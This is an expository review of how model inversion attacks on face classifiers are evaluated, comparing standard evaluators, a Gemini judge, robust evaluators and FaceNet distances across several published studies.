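Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, took reconstructions that a separate judge had classified as not showing the intended person and gave them to standard evaluation models. On FaceScrub, an InceptionV3 network still assigned 89.04% of them to that person, and a MaxViT network assigned 73.95%. In a second setting, on CelebA, the figure was 97.55%. For comparison, they paired random FFHQ photographs with random names, and the evaluation models assigned fewer than 1% of the photographs to the paired name.

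The paper doesn't say who or what the separate judge was in this experiment. In a larger reassessment of 27 combinations of attack, target model and image collections, the judge was Gemini 2.0, a language model that also accepts images. Gemini received one reconstruction and four real photographs of the intended person, and answered yes or no when asked whether they showed the same person. The table gives five of the results. PLGMI is an attack that trains its generator on public images labelled by the target model.

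| Target model and its training images | Search | Usual evaluator accepts | Gemini accepts | Usual evaluator accepts, among images Gemini accepted | Usual evaluator accepts, among images Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | Plug & Play | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| VGG16, CelebA | PLGMI | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| VGG16, CelebA | Chen and colleagues | 73.1% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
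| VGG16, CelebA | Kahla and colleagues (label-only) | 80.9% | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | Plug & Play | 82.0% | 74.6% | 89.1% | 61.1% |

Gemini accepted at most 80% of the images in each of the 27 combinations, although the usual evaluator accepted over 90% in several. The label-only search was still mostly as successful when Gemini judged its images, so searching without gradients can also produce good likenesses by this standard.

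The last column, which Ho and colleagues call the false-positive rate, is the share of the faces Gemini rejected that the usual evaluator accepted. For PLGMI it is 99.5%, but Gemini rejected only a minority of the faces. Of the faces that the usual evaluator accepted, Gemini rejected about 26% for PLGMI and 71% for Plug & Play on FaceScrub.

The last two columns are more troubling because they are nearly equal for faces. Whether the usual evaluator accepted a face barely predicts whether Gemini did. The two agree more often on dogs, where a reconstruction only has to show the right breed.

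When the two judges disagree, we need other evidence to tell which is wrong. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini accepted as a match 93.8% of the pairs that showed the same person and 4.4% of the pairs that didn't. To check Gemini on reconstructions, Ho and colleagues asked four people about each of 300 images and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people accepted. Of the faces that people rejected, it accepted 23% in one comparison and 15% in another, while the usual evaluator accepted 44%.

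So people also rejected many faces that the usual evaluator accepted, and Gemini was more lenient than people. But 44% is about half the rate in the FaceScrub row. The sample mixed ten settings and left out the 85 images on which people disagreed, which probably included most of the partial likenesses. If Gemini wrongly accepts 15% to 23% of bad reconstructions, many of the 28.4% it accepted on FaceScrub could be mistakes, which would also help explain why the last two columns are so similar there.

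### What the random photographs leave open

Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the false positives contain Type I adversarial features. A Type I adversarial example looks clearly different from the members of a class, yet the classifier still assigns it to that class. The more familiar Type II example is an image whose classification changes after an invisible alteration. They show that false positives in model inversion meet the formal definition of Type I examples. This follows almost directly, since both definitions require only that the classifier accept an image and an ideal judge reject it. Neither definition specifies what in the image causes the classifier to accept it.

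The evidence about the cause is the comparison with random photographs, which is incomplete because nobody optimised those photographs to resemble the people whose names they received. A reconstruction comes from a search for one person, so it may have picked up some of that person's real traits, such as the width of the jaw or the spacing of the eyes, without becoming a convincing likeness. An evaluation model could then choose the right name based on those traits.

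The two judges also perform different tasks. The evaluation model has to choose one of 530 people, while Gemini classifies whether two sets of pictures show the same individual. Given a photograph of the sister of one of the 530, an excellent evaluation model might well choose that person, because the other 529 look less similar, while Gemini should classify the two as different people. Both results would be correct, and the random photographs would still score below 1%.

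A better control would use unoptimised photographs that resemble the intended person about as much as the rejected reconstructions do. If the evaluation model accepted far more of the reconstructions than of the photographs, resemblance couldn't explain the difference.

Another result in the same paper is better evidence for invisible patterns than the random photographs are, although Gemini's errors weaken it too. Ho and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-101 with one trained with TL-DMI, a defence that freezes a network's early layers. Gemini accepted nearly the same share of the faces for both networks, 28.7% and 25.1%, but the usual evaluator's acceptance fell from 84.7% to 34.2%. Even among the faces that Gemini accepted, it fell from 89.6% to 42.9%. We wouldn't expect such a large fall if the usual evaluator responded mainly to visible likeness. Ho and colleagues' explanation is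 that freezing the early layers makes the target's features less like the evaluator's, so fewer adversarial patterns carry over.

A generator also doesn't rule such patterns out. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) searched the latent space of a pretrained image autoencoder and still found images that many classifiers not used in the search got wrong. The changes were mostly smooth rather than resembling static. Their searches started from real photographs and aimed for a wrong answer, so we can't infer from them how often model inversion produces such images. But removing the off-manifold part of a gradient leaves whatever the classifier responds to along the manifold, and some of that can be misleading.

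### The same images under a robust evaluator

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith and colleagues scored the same saved reconstructions with the usual InceptionV3 evaluator and with their robust one, which has the same architecture but relies less on invisible patterns. The last column below gives the distance to the nearest training photograph of the intended person, measured in the features of FaceNet, a separately trained face recognition network.

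| ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub | Usual evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Robust training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Robust training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| Towards non-robust features | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |

For the ordinary target, the accepted share falls by 36 percentage points when the robust evaluator replaces the usual one. Both evaluators choose among the same 530 people, so the drop can't come from a difference in the question asked, as it could with Gemini. A general lack of accuracy can't explain it either, since the robust evaluator recognises 93.3% of real test photographs and the usual evaluator 96.9%. The drop supports the view that many accepted faces depend on patterns that a robust classifier ignores.

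Even so, the robust evaluator ranked the intended person among its top five for 76.1% of these images, compared with about 1% for guessing. Most of the faces therefore seem to contain some real information about the person, as partial likenesses would. The two explanations for the false positives are compatible, since a single face could have both a few of the person's visible traits and an invisible pattern that raises its score.

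On CelebA, the robust evaluator accepted slightly more of the ordinary target's reconstructions than the usual evaluator did (51.8% compared with 45.9%), even though it was less accurate on real photographs (83.4% compared with 91.2%). So the large fall on FaceScrub doesn't happen on every dataset.

If the robust evaluator is right, the usual evaluator makes the opposite error on the robust targets. It accepts only 43.0% of the images from the more strongly trained target, while the robust evaluator accepts 90.1%. Smith and colleagues argue that an ordinary evaluator can miss visible facial structure when the target relies on robust features. But the robust evaluator and the robust target share a training method, so they may favour the same features, which is a version of the original objection to the usual evaluator. Smith and colleagues therefore treat neither evaluator as ground truth.

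Measuring with FaceNet gives a result between the other two. The images from the weaker robust target are closer to the real photographs than those from the ordinary target, while the images from the stronger robust target are slightly further away. This suggests that the usual evaluator scores the robust targets' images too low, but not that robust targets reveal twice as much as ordinary ones. Having people judge the same images would be a better test.

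### Classifiers trained on random labels

Another way to test what the classifier contributes is to keep the generator unchanged and break the link between faces and names. Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the FaceScrub training photographs, so that each class contained a random mixture of people. They trained a ResNet-152 until it had memorised 99.6% of these labels, though its accuracy on new photographs was only 0.1%, about chance. They then ran the usual Plug & Play search against it with the same StyleGAN2 generator.

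Attack accuracy has no meaning here, because a class no longer corresponds to a person. Instead, they measured the FaceNet distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in the chosen class. It averaged 0.768 for a network trained on the true labels and 1.249 for the one trained on shuffled labels. The averages for a ResNet-18 were almost the same, at 0.781 and 1.251. The larger distances are close to the 1.225 for the classifier trained towards non-robust features, which the search almost never inverted successfully.

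If the generator alone had produced the likenesses, shuffling the labels wouldn't have mattered. What it had learned about faces in general was the same in both runs, and the shuffling removed only what the classifier had learned about the features each person's photographs share. This fits the failure of the prior-only baseline in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The shuffled classes also had an advantage on this measure, because each contained many different people and an arbitrary face was more likely to be close to one of them.

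Torp and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't cause this kind of leakage, but a narrower reading is safer. Latent search recovers what a class's photographs have in common, and with shuffled labels the photographs in each class had nothing in common. The network still gave almost every photograph its assigned label, so its weights must have contained a great deal about individual photographs. A different method might recover some of that information, as Haim and colleagues did for small networks. The network trained on shuffled labels may also have been harder to search, for reasons unrelated to the information it contained.

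In a companion experiment, Torp and colleagues kept the labels but deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a ResNet-152. The network still reached a test accuracy of 91.0%, and the search against it had an attack accuracy of 59.2%. The attack accuracy was 63.4% against an ordinary network that they stopped training early, at a test accuracy of 91.7%.

The reconstructions were complete faces, although the classifier received only about 1,100 of the 50,176 pixels in each photograph. A thumbnail of 33 by 33 pixels has about as many, which can be enough to identify somebody. The generator must have supplied most of the skin, hair and background between those pixels. Even when the identity is right, a reconstruction can therefore contain many details that the classifier never learned and that needn't match the real person.

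### People that the generator cannot produce

A search can also end on the wrong face because the generator can't produce the right one. Suppose a classifier's score for a person is the sum of two numbers, one for the width of the jaw and one for the size of the beard. A real photograph has a jaw of 1 and a beard of 2, so it scores 3. If the generator never makes beards, its closest likeness has a jaw of 1 and scores only 1. A search for a higher score will keep widening the jaw. At a jaw width of 3, the image scores as highly as the real photograph but looks less like the person than the image with a jaw of 1. The search has made up for the missing beard by exaggerating the jaw, without using any invisible pattern.

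How often this happens depends partly on how closely the generator's training images match the private ones. Peng, Han and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), tested this by mixing the two collections in different proportions:

P′ = αP_public + (1 − α)P_private

They used each mixture as the prior for the search and measured its statistical distance from the private collection. Attack performance fell steadily as that distance grew. However, every mixture with α below 1 contains private photographs, so at smaller distances the generator may also have learned to reproduce the target people. The experiment confirms that the match between the prior and the private collection matters, but it exaggerates what an attacker could gain by choosing better public images.

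A more realistic comparison uses two public collections, neither of which includes the target people. Peng and colleagues ran the attack by Chen and colleagues against a VGG16 trained on CelebA. Attack accuracy was 72.8% with a generator trained on other people from CelebA and 41.2% with one trained on FFHQ. Both collections consist of ordinary face photographs, so differences that seem minor, perhaps in cropping or pose, can lower accuracy considerably.

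The usual evaluator can understate this loss. When Ho and colleagues made the same generator change in PLGMI, the usual evaluator's acceptance rate fell by 10 percentage points, from 98.7% to 88.7%, while Gemini's fell by about 25, from 73.7% to 48.5%. For the attack by Chen and colleagues, both rates fell by about 31 points.

Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to probability, since the generator may be able to produce an image close to the private person, but so rarely that the search is unlikely to reach it. They adjust the generator during the attack so that it more often makes faces like the best reconstructions so far. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, this raised attack accuracy from 80.8% to as much as 88.5%. The adjustment needs to start from images that the discriminator rates as realistic. Without that condition, attack accuracy dropped by roughly 13% to 22%. The target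 model's own scores also determine which reconstructions count as the best, so if some of those are false positives, the generator will learn to make more of them.

### More freedom inside the generator

A generator's range also depends on which codes the search may use. A code of 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a Euclidean length between 8 and 12, so the generator was almost certainly never trained on a code of length 15. Allowing such codes lets the search find images of more people, but also more malformed images.

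Qiu, Fang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024), adjust the generator's internal features as well as its latent code. StyleGAN2 builds an image in stages, with early stages setting the pose and the shape of the face and later ones adding detail. The search first adjusts the code w, then the features that come out of the first stage, then those of the second, and so on. At each stage, it keeps the features within a fixed distance of their starting values. Adjusting features gives the search many more numbers to change than the code alone, and at later stages it comes closer to adjusting pixels.

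They found that attack accuracy was highest when the search stopped after adjusting three sets of internal features, in a small test on ten people with a DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA as the target. The search couldn't match the person closely enough if it adjusted fewer sets, and if it adjusted more, it began to fit details peculiar to the target model and the images became less realistic. The limit on distance mattered much less, at least in the one case they report, where removing it lowered attack accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.5%.

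With a generator trained on FFHQ, the extra freedom seems to improve the results modestly. For a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 34.5% of the resulting faces, compared with 28.4% for Plug & Play.

The most extreme mismatch involves MetFaces, a collection of 1,336 faces from works of art. Qiu and colleagues used a generator trained on it and raised attack accuracy against a ResNet-18 from 62.8% to 94.9% by adjusting internal features. But when Ho and colleagues ran the same attack, the usual evaluator accepted 72.5% of the faces, while Gemini accepted 1.56%.

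Gemini may have rejected some of these faces because they looked like paintings. Its instructions allowed for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, but not for a change of medium. FaceNet distances support this possibility. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, adjusting internal features reduced the distance from 1.035 to 0.838. That is much closer to the 0.768 that Torp and colleagues found with true labels than to the 1.249 they found with shuffled ones. So these faces probably resemble the intended people more than Gemini's answers suggest, though much less than you would expect from an attack accuracy of 94.9%.
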